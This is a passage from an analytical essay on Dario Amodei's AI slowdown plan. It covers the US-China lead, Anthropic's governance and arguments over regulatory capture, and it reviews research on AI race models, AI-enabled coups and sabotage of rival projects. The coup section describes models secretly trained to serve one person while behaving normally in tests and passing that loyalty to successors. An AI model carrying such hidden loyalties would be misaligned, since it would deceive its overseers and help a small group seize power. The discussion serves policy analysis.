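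An American company that used its whole lead for safety could therefore regain it, but only if it stopped pacing. At 1.9 times China's speed, it would gain 0.9 months of progress on China every month and recover a three-month lead in a little over three months. Parrack prefers a steadier approach in which American companies devote just enough compute to research to match or modestly outpace China, and the rest to safety, security and running models.

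In his example, China has 1 unit of compute, America has 9, and China puts half of its unit into research. If an American effort matched that half unit, the United States would have 8.5 units left and China 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. Even if their models were equally good, America could run 17 times as many AI workers. Such an enormous advantage over everyone else should worry anyone who fears that one state could dominate the rest.

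Parrack considers several ways the argument could fail. China could pool its compute in a single project while American companies divided theirs, or export controls could break down. Spies could also steal a model's weights and suddenly erase the lead. He thinks pacing would help prevent theft, because companies could use the time to improve their security, which is not yet good enough to stop a determined state.

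He also doubts that caution delays development as much as people assume. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already set OpenAI back by weeks to months. If a 60-day wait prevented a month-long shutdown, the net delay would be one month.

If Chinese companies stay close partly by copying American models through distillation, as Anthropic says, slower American progress would slow them too, because they would have less to copy. Each American wait would then use up less of the lead than the table assumes. A successful crackdown on distillation would weaken this effect by making Chinese companies less dependent on American progress, but it should also make them slower overall.

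Amodei's answer on China in Part 2 is similar to Parrack's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises Amodei as saying that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei backs the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills in Congress. Mowshowitz agrees with him about China, but doesn't share his confidence that careful work and moderate caution can make the risks very small.

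### "A gift to China"

Some critics think any slowdown is too risky for America. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, published by the British website UnHerd, says a country can win the AI race either by owning the open-weight model that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first. He argues that Amodei's plan threatens America's chances of doing either.

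The China condition directly addresses the worry about superintelligence, since it requires American companies to stop slowing down before China overtakes them. Leavy could still object that nobody will know when that moment has come. Estimates of the lead range from three to seven months, so companies could pass the limit without noticing.

His point about open-weight models is harder to answer. Amodei wants someone to be able to withdraw a model if something goes wrong, which is impossible with an open-weight one. Leavy writes that China already leads in open-weight models, and that users downloaded the Chinese model Qwen three billion times in six months. Exempting weaker models from the rules might not solve this, because the best Chinese open-weight model is only about three months behind the frontier. An American model that could compete with it would also be close to the frontier,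 so the rules might well cover it. If they did, developers in poorer countries would have another reason to build on Chinese models.

### Why China would tolerate the lead

Critics on the other side object to pursuing a lead. Bauschard asks what the United States is supposed to lead in. The United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China has AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. An American company could release the best model in September and a Chinese one could beat it in October. He thinks a lead matters only if it lets one side do something the other can't counter, such as launching a cyberattack on the other side's weapons that the other side can neither detect nor recover from.

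This makes the time budget hard to set. A government would allow one 90-day wait if it measured the lead by general benchmarks, but two if it measured by cybersecurity. Amodei's main fear about China is military, so measuring military abilities would make sense, but those are the abilities governments are most likely to keep secret.

Bauschard also finds a contradiction in the September essay. Amodei warns that AI could escape human control, but assumes in discussing China that the same AI will obey the Chinese government. The contradiction is not as deep as Bauschard suggests, because Amodei treats these as two separate possibilities. In one, careless Chinese projects lose control of their AI, and in the other, they keep control and use the AI against democracies.

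A growing American lead could provoke China. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to artificial general intelligence, they might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt American AI projects before the advantage became permanent. He writes that an overwhelming lead could look to China "like a closing window". Amodei could reply that pacing makes the window close more slowly, but his promise to widen the lead over the next three to five years could still add to Beijing's fears.

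Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, quoted the technology commentator Xiang Ligang, who called Amodei's proposals "hostile" and "groundless". Xiang said Amodei admits pacing will eventually require China's cooperation, yet wants to restrict its chips, computing power and models. Other experts in the article attributed this to Anthropic's commercial interests.

The view of China's commerce ministry is less clear, because the statement reported as its response to the essay may not have been about Amodei at all. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported that the ministry had called the essay proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony in AI". But the Global Times article that Stan cites describes a ministry statement from days before the essay came out, in reply to American accusations about distillation.

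Amodei's language may itself make cooperation with China harder. A reader's letter, The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), argues that China can hardly be expected to negotiate after he has called it a "grave danger". The letter, by a freelance policy adviser, cites a study that found the public less willing to cooperate against a shared threat after reading negative descriptions of an adversary, but concedes that the study did not cover political leaders. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accuses Amodei of agitating for an AI cold war and notes that he told CBS News he has "a hawkish position on China". Amodei denies wanting a cold war, and in Part 2 he asks the United States to seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls".

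Those aims can be compatible, since rivals often pressure each other while negotiating, but it depends on what the pressure is for. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to threaten to throttle China's AI in order to get a deal in which both sides slow down. The threat works only if the United States would hold back once China agreed. If Washington intends to keep the controls and widen the lead whatever China does, China gains little by agreeing.

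Lifland doubts that one or two more years would be enough to make superintelligent AI safe. He thinks it will take many years of slowdown, more than any American lead could cover. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to get an international agreement. He accepts Amodei's condition only as a fallback, saying that if China is determined to race anyway, American companies should resume "as slowly as possible without losing to China".

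However, a pause during negotiations would also use up the lead. If the lead were three months, American diplomats would have about three months before China caught up, unless China paused as well. The talks that led to the 1972 agreement limiting American and Soviet missiles took two and a half years.

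## What the leading companies gain and who would check them

Amodei's slowdown plan relies on an American lead over China, but the models that make up that lead belong to Anthropic, OpenAI and a few other companies, not to the US government. Policies that keep the United States ahead therefore also affect how much those companies earn, how many people depend on them, and how hard they are to restrain. Some critics suspect that the policies are meant to benefit the companies. Amodei denies this, though he agrees that companies like his need checks.

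### How a national lead becomes company power

Chip export controls limit how many good models Chinese companies can train and run. Amodei wrote in June that the controls had been "a major contributor" to America's lead, and he wants Washington to tighten them. Tighter controls reduce Nvidia's sales, but they do Anthropic little harm and may even help it, because Anthropic needs enormous numbers of chips and Nvidia can offer American buyers the ones it can't sell in China.

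Curbs on distillation mostly affect prices. Suppose Anthropic charges $10 for a task, and a Chinese company that has copied much of Claude's ability does it slightly worse for $2. Many customers will choose the cheaper model. If a crackdown leaves the Chinese model a year behind instead of three months, fewer customers will choose it, and Anthropic can keep its price high unless an American rival undercuts it. Anthropic can then spend the extra income on training its next model.

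Government contracts bring in much less money. The Pentagon agreement that Anthropic lost was worth less in a year than the company now takes in each day. Contracts matter more because agencies come to depend on their suppliers. The Pentagon needed more than six months to replace Claude in its classified work.

Competition among American companies limits their power over customers, who can leave a company that raises its prices or treats them badly. But it gives nobody a vote on what the companies build next, and it also pushes them to build it quickly.

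### What the companies are worth

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, up 45 percent from the previous quarter. Mowshowitz considers that slow by Anthropic's standards and thinks the company struggled relative to OpenAI that quarter. Anthropic had raised $141 billion from investors, still had $131 billion of it, and had committed to spending roughly $800 billion on compute.

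Anthropic sold its first public shares at $83 each on 19 November. They closed that day at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). OpenAI, still private, had been seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Which company is worth more could easily change, since Anthropic's shares fell below their first-day price within a week.

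A valuation measures what investors expect a company to earn, so it is only an indirect sign of power. An episode from February is better evidence of the influence these companies already have. Anthropic released plug-ins that let its Claude Cowork product handle tasks in fields such as sales and finance, and investors sold off about a trillion dollars' worth of software shares because they feared that AI would make the software obsolete. Anthropic didn't control those investors, but a company whose product launches can move markets that much has power over other businesses, including many that have never bought anything from it.

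### What Amodei concedes

Amodei discussed this power on an Indian podcast the same month. Angelo (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, quotes him as "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much of it had gathered in the industry, "almost overnight, almost by accident". He saw "a certain randomness" in who ends up leading such companies. If he is right, running a frontier company is a poor qualification for deciding how AI should affect everyone else.

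His comparison with the East India Company in June was more alarming. The company began as a trading business, raised its own army and came to govern much of India. Parliament started to regulate it in 1773, but the British government did not take over its territory until 1858. AI companies have no armies, but the history suggests that a state can take decades to regain control of a company it has allowed to grow powerful.

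Amodei wants checks on both companies and governments. For companies, he proposes regulation and "more separation of power and accountability than is typical for private entities". His example is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body meant to hold Anthropic to its mission, and he wants the industry to look for arrangements that go further.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Trust has five seats for people with no financial interest in Anthropic. A special share lets it choose and remove four of the company's seven directors. At least on paper, those four could vote together to replace Amodei as chief executive.

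*Anthropic's dual-class share structure* (Lichtenberg, 2026) names the four trustees serving in October. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity, is the chair. The others are Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, and Richard Fontaine, who heads CNAS, the think tank that has published estimates of the American lead in compute. The trustees choose their own successors. Shah and Fontaine also commented on drafts of Amodei's June essay. People who are financially independent of a chief executive can still share his worldview, though commenting on the drafts doesn't make these two trustees Amodei's allies.

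Anthropic's seven founders control most of what the Trust doesn't. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, explains that a single founders' share carries 50.1 percent of the vote on general shareholder matters. The founders use it to elect the other three directors. Each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $23 billion at the first day's closing price. They have pledged to give away 80 percent of their stakes, but this would not reduce their votes.

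Anthropic warns that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. This limit protects the company from investors who might want it to put profit before safety, and from Abu Dhabi's MGX, but it also means that buying shares gives the public no control.

The founders also have a way to resist the Trust. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, the Trust must designate one of its four directors whose appointment, or removal without alleged misconduct, needs a board committee's approval. If the committee refuses, it can let Anthropic's employees vote on the decision. Reuters reported in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* that Amodei's sister Daniela, the company's president, sits on the committee. If the designated director sided with the founders' three directors, they would have four votes, a majority of the board.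 This helps explain why Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

In October, one of the Trust's four board seats was empty, which left three directors it had chosen and three it hadn't. loops (2026) notes in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the chief executive broke ties under the charter then in force. Until the Trust filled the seat, Amodei could have decided an evenly split vote on his own future, unless another rule required him to step aside.

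Outsiders can't fully judge the Trust because Anthropic has not published the agreement that governs it. Fortune (2026) reported in June, before the share sale, that a large enough majority of investors could end the arrangement. It is also unclear who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model. In *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, said he had seen no explicit requirement to leave that decision to the board. He called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

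OpenAI has stronger formal controls in one respect. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company, and its safety committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Under OpenAI's internal rules, Altman or a designated substitute decides whether a model is safe enough to release, unless the committee steps in.

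OpenAI has already shown how such controls can fail. In November 2023, its board dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and he was back four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. The episode showed that a board can have the legal right to remove a chief executive and still be forced to reverse the decision. It didn't test whether a board can stop a dangerous model, because an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than worries about AI safety. Anthropic's employee vote gives staff a formal role in a similar dispute, and staff who own shares may not welcome a director who wants to slow the company down.

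### The right combination of governments

On 13 September, the day after Amodei published his slowdown plan, CBS asked him whether he would give up the technology to the government. He said he would, to "the right combination of governments", in an exchange reprinted in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026). He worried that one government could abuse AI as easily as one company could. When CBS asked if he was really willing to hand over Anthropic, he retreated a little, saying he didn't know about "handing over" but democratically elected governments might exercise "some kind of oversight, some kind of joint governance".

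This goes further than saying that voters and courts can keep a democratic leader in check, because if no single government can safely control the technology, the American government can't either. Under joint governance, a company might need approval from several countries before releasing its strongest model, which would make it harder for one president to misuse AI. The United States would have to let foreign governments block American products, a large concession for the country leading in AI. Amodei's June coalition would not require this, since each member would keep full authority over its own affairs.

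Amodei told CBS that joint governance would be "the work of years", yet he expects powerful AI much sooner. In February he had suggested that representative governments might have some input into Claude's constitution, which sets out the values Anthropic wants the model to have, but not yet, because legislatures are so slow. The interview does not establish Lovely's conclusion that Amodei would never accept a fully subordinate position to any government or group of governments. Amodei has asked for laws that would let the government block Anthropic's models, and the company would have to obey them. Until such laws exist, he and a few colleagues make the decisions.

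### The argument over handing control to AI

On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She cited people familiar with internal discussions and an old company slide describing a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

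A handover like that could also give companies more power. If courts let Claude decide who gets bail, Anthropic's choices in training the model would affect every defendant, even though no law had given the company a role in those decisions.

Two rival executives had said, without naming Anthropic, that they opposed such a future. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Altman said he wanted people to have "agency over the future", and at a New York Times conference he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

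Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He opposes letting AI govern but often supports letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug (Mills, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, 2026). He accused rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they repeated slogans about human control without building anything different. Axios told Castro that it stood by its reporting (Castro, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, 2026).

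The public evidence supports Amodei on most points. His remark that people should turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI fits his distinction, because an AI that drives more safely than a person isn't governing anyone. He had also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Readers can't check what Axios's sources said about other employees, and the slide was several years old.

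In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people. This older idea is harder to reconcile with his warnings about concentrated power, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. He offered it as one possibility and suggested that the AI's judgement could derive from human values. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) pointed out that his denial did not address his earlier remarks.

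The companies differ more in how they talk about their work than in what they do. Like Anthropic, OpenAI sells AI that works with less and less supervision. By September, Claude was already writing more than 90 percent of Anthropic's code and speeding up work on its own successor. Each piece of that work is a task in Amodei's sense. But if employees no longer understand how the pieces fit together, they may lose control of the result even though no one decided to give it up.

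### Whether the proposals favour Anthropic

Karpf believes Amodei is sincere about the dangers, but calls the slowdown plan "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic". The company already does much of the testing it wants the government to require, so the rules would cost it less than they would cost a competitor starting from nothing. Karpf also expects Anthropic to revise its promises whenever they get in its way.

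Karpf's most detailed criticism concerns the outside evaluators Amodei wants inside every frontier company. He argues that supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose huge fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If it paid evaluators the same as its own staff, they would depend on the company they were judging. If they earned a fifth as much, many would eventually apply for a job there. Karpf compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

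Amodei's November proposals partly address this. They would put much of the plan into law, binding Anthropic as well as its rivals. A public agency could charge every frontier company a fee and pay the evaluators itself, so that no evaluator depended financially on the company it inspected. Evaluators would probably still earn less than people in the industry, a problem that agencies supervising banks also have.

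Not every proposal benefits Anthropic, either. The export controls and the crackdown on distillation burden it very little. But another proposal would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would hurt whichever company was ahead, because it would have to wait first while the others caught up. As Mowshowitz reads its October filing, Anthropic told investors that its business would lose to rivals unless it used AI to build better AI. A month later, Amodei asked Congress to slow that process.

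Supporting a law that hurts your business is good evidence of sincerity if the law has a chance of passing. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that Amodei's proposals had met a chilly reception outside Anthropic, so he has risked little by supporting them so far. His support would be stronger evidence if a bill that included the wait came close to passing and Anthropic still lobbied for it.

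### Sacks and regulatory capture

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, has accused Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, where an industry gains so much influence over its regulators that the rules serve the industry. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits on frontier AI* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) repeats an Axios report of the charge from early December. In September, Sacks had already called the alarm about AI a political ploy by the major players, according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026).

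People who want regulation worry about capture too. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no rules but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design them.

When rules protect large companies, they usually do so by imposing a fixed cost that small ones can't afford. If the required tests cost $20 million per model, a start-up with $40 million would spend half its money on testing one model, while Anthropic earns that much in about three hours. But Amodei's June proposal covers only models trained with more than a set amount of compute, so the start-up would probably be exempt. A newcomer training a frontier model would need billions of dollars for chips, a much bigger obstacle than the tests.

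Regulatory capture is more likely when officials write the tests. Few people outside the companies understand frontier models well, so a regulator might rely on Anthropic's staff for advice and end up with standards that suit closed models like Claude. Such standards would put developers of open-weight models at the greatest disadvantage, because nobody can withdraw those models after release. Congress could reduce the risk of capture by paying for independent experts and publishing the tests, but it can't eliminate that risk, since any regulator of a new technology has to learn from the companies that make it.

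CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reported that Sacks prefers to leave safety to the developers. That would leave few regulators for companies to capture, but the executives he accuses of a ploy would decide for themselves which models were safe. His position makes more sense if the danger is small, as he thinks it is. "I think this is becoming a panic," he told CBS.

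The size of the danger doesn't depend on who profits from the warnings. Companies that sell smoke alarms profit when people fear fires, but fires are still dangerous. Tegmark, who rejects Amodei's strategy, thinks the danger is greater than Amodei does.

Amodei said on the February podcast, "Warning about risks is not in our commercial interest." That is partly right, because warnings invite regulation and frighten customers, though they can also make a product sound impressive. When Anthropic wrote its filing for investors, it had a legal duty to disclose risks and a strong reason to make the company attractive. Mowshowitz, who worries a great deal about extinction, thought the filing played down the danger. If Anthropic had believed that fear would help sell shares, it would probably have emphasized the danger instead.

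### Whether anyone asked the public

Better evaluators and fairer tests of the technology would not satisfy Lovely, because he thinks "any legitimate democratic process would start with deciding whether to build it". He argues that the public would never vote for machines designed to replace its labour, and that Amodei made that choice for everyone while believing it might lead to human extinction.

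Companies usually seek what they call democratic input after deciding to build a system. Anthropic once worked with a nonprofit to gather the views of about 1,000 Americans on the principles Claude should follow. Lovely compares this to market research, since the company decides what to do with the answers and doesn't ask whether Claude should exist. He also asks readers to imagine an entrepreneur who built the first nuclear weapon and was merely open to governments having a say in its use.

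People have rarely voted on a new technology before anyone built it. Elected governments could have banned frontier AI at any time and haven't, but that is weak evidence of consent, since most Americans in the poll Austin cited wanted a pause.

Amodei's best defence is that the public would not get a choice without Anthropic either. If the company closed, its customers would move to OpenAI and Google, and many of its researchers would probably follow. The best models might arrive a little later, from companies that had not made Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators. This is a fair reason to doubt that quitting would help, as long as Anthropic really is more careful than its replacements. But any company can believe it is more careful than its rivals, and each one that joins for this reason gives the others more reason to hurry.

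The defence also applies only to a company acting alone. Congress could stop all the American companies at once, and none would lose its place to a less careful American rival. They could still lose their places to a Chinese rival, which is why people who argue for staying in the race keep bringing up China.

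## What research says about leads, races and seizures of power

Amodei and Altman would both gain if democracies took their advice, so this section tests their argument against research by people who don't run frontier companies. Most of this research assumes that powerful AI is coming soon, and is therefore more useful for judging the other three premises: that the leader gains great power, that an authoritarian leader would be worse, and that voters, courts and legislatures can check a democratic one. It also helps in judging whether the premises support the conclusion that democracies should try to lead.

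### A race in which caution costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI, in which a team can finish sooner by taking fewer precautions. The model has four variables:

- Capability: how good a team is at building AI. Each team gets a random value between 0 and some maximum.
- Safety: how careful a team chooses to be, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
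- Enmity: how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
- The number of teams.

A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. If that team's safety is 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of succeeding and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster. If the AI succeeds, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 minus the level of enmity. If it causes a disaster, every team gets 0.

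Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the answer is a short formula:

*leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1*

Here the lead is the gap in capability between the best team and the second best. For two teams with an enmity of 0.5 and a wide lead of 0.4, the formula gives the leader a safety of 0.8. The follower could win only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.4, which would make winning worth just under 0.4 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4, so the follower has no reason to cut its safety that far. If the leader raised its safety to 0.9, the follower could win with a safety of almost 0.5, which is better than the 0.45 it would get by losing. The leader therefore can't raise its safety above 0.8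 without giving the follower a reason to try to win, and the chance of disaster is 20 percent.

With a narrow lead of 0.1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. This supports Amodei's claim that a lead lets companies be careful, which is the idea behind his September slowdown plan.

But enmity matters as much as the lead. If enmity in the first example doubles to 1, the leader's safety falls from 0.8 to 0.4 with the same lead. A policy that widens the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 leaves safety unchanged if it also raises enmity from 0.5 to 0.75. Export controls could plausibly both widen the lead and raise enmity.

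The danger also grows with the number of teams in most versions of the model, and with how much teams know about their own and each other's capability. Teams that know they are closely matched take the biggest risks. In one example, two teams have an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, so ability can matter up to twice as much as cutting corners. By the model's formulas, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows either's capability, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if both know both. With five teams and full information, it is 67 percent.

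This is a problem for anyone who wants more openness about how capable each company's models are. However, Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy makes it harder for the teams to build the trust and reach the agreements that could let them escape the equilibrium altogether. Outside evaluators might make a race worse if they only published rankings, but enforcing a minimum level of safety would change the rules the teams compete under.

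### What the winner does with the prize

The competitors in the model are teams, not countries, so the lead it uses is the one over the nearest rival. If the best American company has a capability of 1.5, a second American company 1.4 and a Chinese company 0.9, the formula uses the 0.1 gap between the two American companies rather than the leader's 0.6 gap over the Chinese one.

American companies may mind losing to each other less than they mind losing to China. The original model gives every pair of teams the same enmity, but the same reasoning works with different values. If the second American company has an enmity of 0.2, the leader can raise its safety to 0.5 before that company overtakes it. If the Chinese company has an enmity of 0.9, the limit for staying ahead of it is about 0.67. The American rival still sets the lower limit, so a wider lead over China wouldn't let the leader choose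 a higher level of safety.

The model also leaves out regulators, treaties and attacks on the leader. Most importantly, it omits what the winner does with the AI. Success is worth 1 to the winner whether it cures diseases or rules the world, and the citizens of the winner's country don't appear in the model. We therefore can't use the model to judge whether a democratic winner would be better than an authoritarian one, or whether anyone could restrain the winner.

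Enmity is also fixed in the model, although in practice it depends on what the losers expect. If China's leaders think an American winner will dictate terms to them, their enmity will be close to 1. If they expect the winner to share the benefits and leave them alone, their enmity might be 0.2, and a lead of 0.2 would be enough for total safety. In Amodei's 2024 plan, the promise of military superiority would tend to raise enmity, and the offer of shared benefits would tend to lower it, but only if China believed the offer.

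A leader with time to be careful may choose not to be. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead to get safety right. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) object that this assumes the US government would want to, and they see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence is properly aligned. In the model, the leader spends all its spare time on safety because success is its only goal, whereas a real company also wants next quarter's revenue.

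Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, because having fewer teams usually reduces the pressure to cut corners. But if all the teams merged into one, it would have no equally capable rival to check it.

### How a small group could take over a democracy

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power without the many helpers a coup normally needs.

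One way to seize power is to replace people with AI that is openly loyal to a single leader. A president could give the jobs of officers and officials to AI systems that take orders only from the president. Each replacement might look like a way to save money, but the last would leave nobody able to refuse an order.

Another is secret loyalty. Someone who controls an AI project could train a model to serve them while it behaves normally in tests. If the armed forces then put that model in their drones, the person who trained it could take command of the drones without holding any military rank. AI systems that help build their successors could pass the loyalty on to later models, even if the people training those models knew nothing about it.

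The remaining way is exclusive access. A few people at a company or in the government might be the only ones able to use an AI far better than any human at strategy, hacking, persuasion and designing weapons. Even if they didn't control the army at first, they could use the AI to win contracts, discredit opponents and break into computer systems until they were strong enough to take over.

The report recommends that companies write rules against using AI to seize power and enforce them even against their own executives, check their models for secret loyalties, and share their strongest systems with several independent groups. It also recommends that governments set principles for their own use of AI, oversee frontier projects, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

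Amodei's June proposals cover some of this. His off switch for autonomous weapons would make it harder for a president to build an obedient army, and his right to AI as good as the government's would limit exclusive access. The proposals mostly leave out secret loyalties, but the outside evaluators he proposed in September would be well placed to look for them because they would see how a company trains its models.

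These routes to power are forecasts, since nobody has yet staged such a coup. It would require AI more capable and dependable than the systems people have used so far. Even so, the report seriously weakens the premise about checks. A constitution works through people who carry out or refuse orders, and a court ruling has little effect if the only guards who could enforce it are machines that obey the losing side. The report does not weaken the premise that an authoritarian leader would be worse, since a dictator could use the same methods with fewer obstacles.

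### Whether a national lead makes a coup easier

Having only a few frontier companies affects the three routes differently. It clearly makes secret loyalties more dangerous. If one company supplies the AI for every drone and ministry, one corrupted model compromises all of them. With three independent suppliers, if one model were corrupted, the other two could still resist, and each supplier could help inspect the others' models.

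Having few suppliers might make it harder for a president to get openly loyal AI, because a company has to be willing to provide it. Hegseth could not have dismissed Anthropic's two conditions so easily if Anthropic had been the only supplier. But a country with a single supplier would depend on the character of that company's executives, who could be plotting to seize power themselves.

The danger from exclusive access depends on how far the plotters' AI is ahead of everyone else's. In December 2026 anyone could download a Chinese model about three months behind the best public ones. A newspaper, a state government or a committee of Congress could run it without an American company's permission. If tighter controls left Chinese models 18 months behind, these institutions would depend much more on American companies for AI good enough to detect or resist a plot.

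A second American company could fill the gap if its models were as good and it shared them. A national lead is therefore least dangerous when several companies are level and all of them give courts, legislatures and rival agencies access, and most dangerous when one company gets far ahead. Amodei expects recursive self-improvement to help the leading country extend its lead, but the same process could also help the leading company extend its lead over its American competitors.

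Secrecy makes this worse. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that a country racing to build superintelligence would have to do it quickly and in secret, so the public would have no say. They agree with Amodei that a world dominated by the United States would be better than one dominated by China or Russia, as long as the United States remains a liberal democracy. But they worry that it wouldn't, because an AI strong enough to defeat other countries' armies also gives the company, project leader or security officials who control it a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country.

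In the race model, merging teams usually reduces the danger. Merging also makes it easier to protect a model from theft, but Davidson and his colleagues warn against putting so much capability in one project. A government could try to address both concerns by keeping several companies and binding them all to the same safety rules. That would take a regulator strong enough to restrain them, and someone would have to check the power concentrated in that regulator.

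### How a rival might respond to a decisive lead

Katzke and Futerman cite Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* and Altman's Washington Post article among writings that favour an American-led race. That is a little unfair to Amodei and Altman, since neither called for a secret government project like the one that built the atomic bomb. But Amodei did want "robust military superiority", and their critique applies to any plan that relies on such superiority.

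For the sake of argument, they accept the assumptions behind the race, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments know this and care above all about survival. China would then have to treat an American project close to success as a threat to its existence, and might attack before the project was finished.

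Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid a serious risk of war. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have no need to race. The United States might hide its progress, but that would be hard because the project needs enormous data centres. Or China might think it had a good chance of winning, but that would require a close race, which would leave no time for safety. A wide lead is safe in the race model because the follower can only speed up or give up, whereas in Katzke and Futerman's argument the follower can also attack.

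Theft creates a similar problem. If China can steal American models, the lead disappears. If it can't, it has more reason to use force.

The argument would no longer hold if AI improved gradually, because other countries could then keep rough parity. But in that case the first country to reach superintelligence would gain no decisive advantage, and racing for it would make little sense. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a race would be too dangerous for the same reasons that it would be worth winning.

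*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) helps describe a middle case. It distinguishes a "strategic monopoly", which would cancel out a rival's nuclear weapons, from "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue others while nuclear deterrence still held. A cyberweapon that could suddenly shut down a country's infrastructure would be an example of the second. Such a weapon would be very valuable, and a rival might not risk nuclear war to stop a state from getting it. A lead of that size fits Amodei's aims best, though nobody could be sure it would stop growing at that point.

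Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to respond to a bid for monopoly with sabotage. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state would start by spying on its rival's AI project. It could then secretly corrupt training data or degrade a training run, launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power, and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Building underground would offer little protection, since it could take three to five times as long, cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and still leave the project vulnerable to hackers and insiders.

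They think the threat alone could prevent a race. If every state knows that rivals will wreck a project that gets too far ahead, none has much reason to race. To keep the standoff stable, they recommend agreeing in advance which actions count as escalation, putting large data centres far from cities, and letting AI inspectors check what a data centre is training without revealing its secrets.

*Superintelligence Strategy* supports some efforts to lead, including making more chips at home, using AI in the armed forces and keeping the Western world at the forefront. One of its three co-authors, Wang, now also runs AI at Meta. But the paper rejects a lead so large that rivals would rather attack than accept it. Whether the leader is a democracy hardly matters to this calculation, because China would fear an American monopoly either way.

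Critics doubt that sabotage would keep the peace. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, note that companies may become very good at resisting hackers and other covert attacks. Rivals could then threaten only missile strikes, which would make the standoff dangerously unstable. This is a problem for Altman and Amodei, who both want American companies to guard their models better, because the security that protects a lead from thieves also takes away a rival's milder options.

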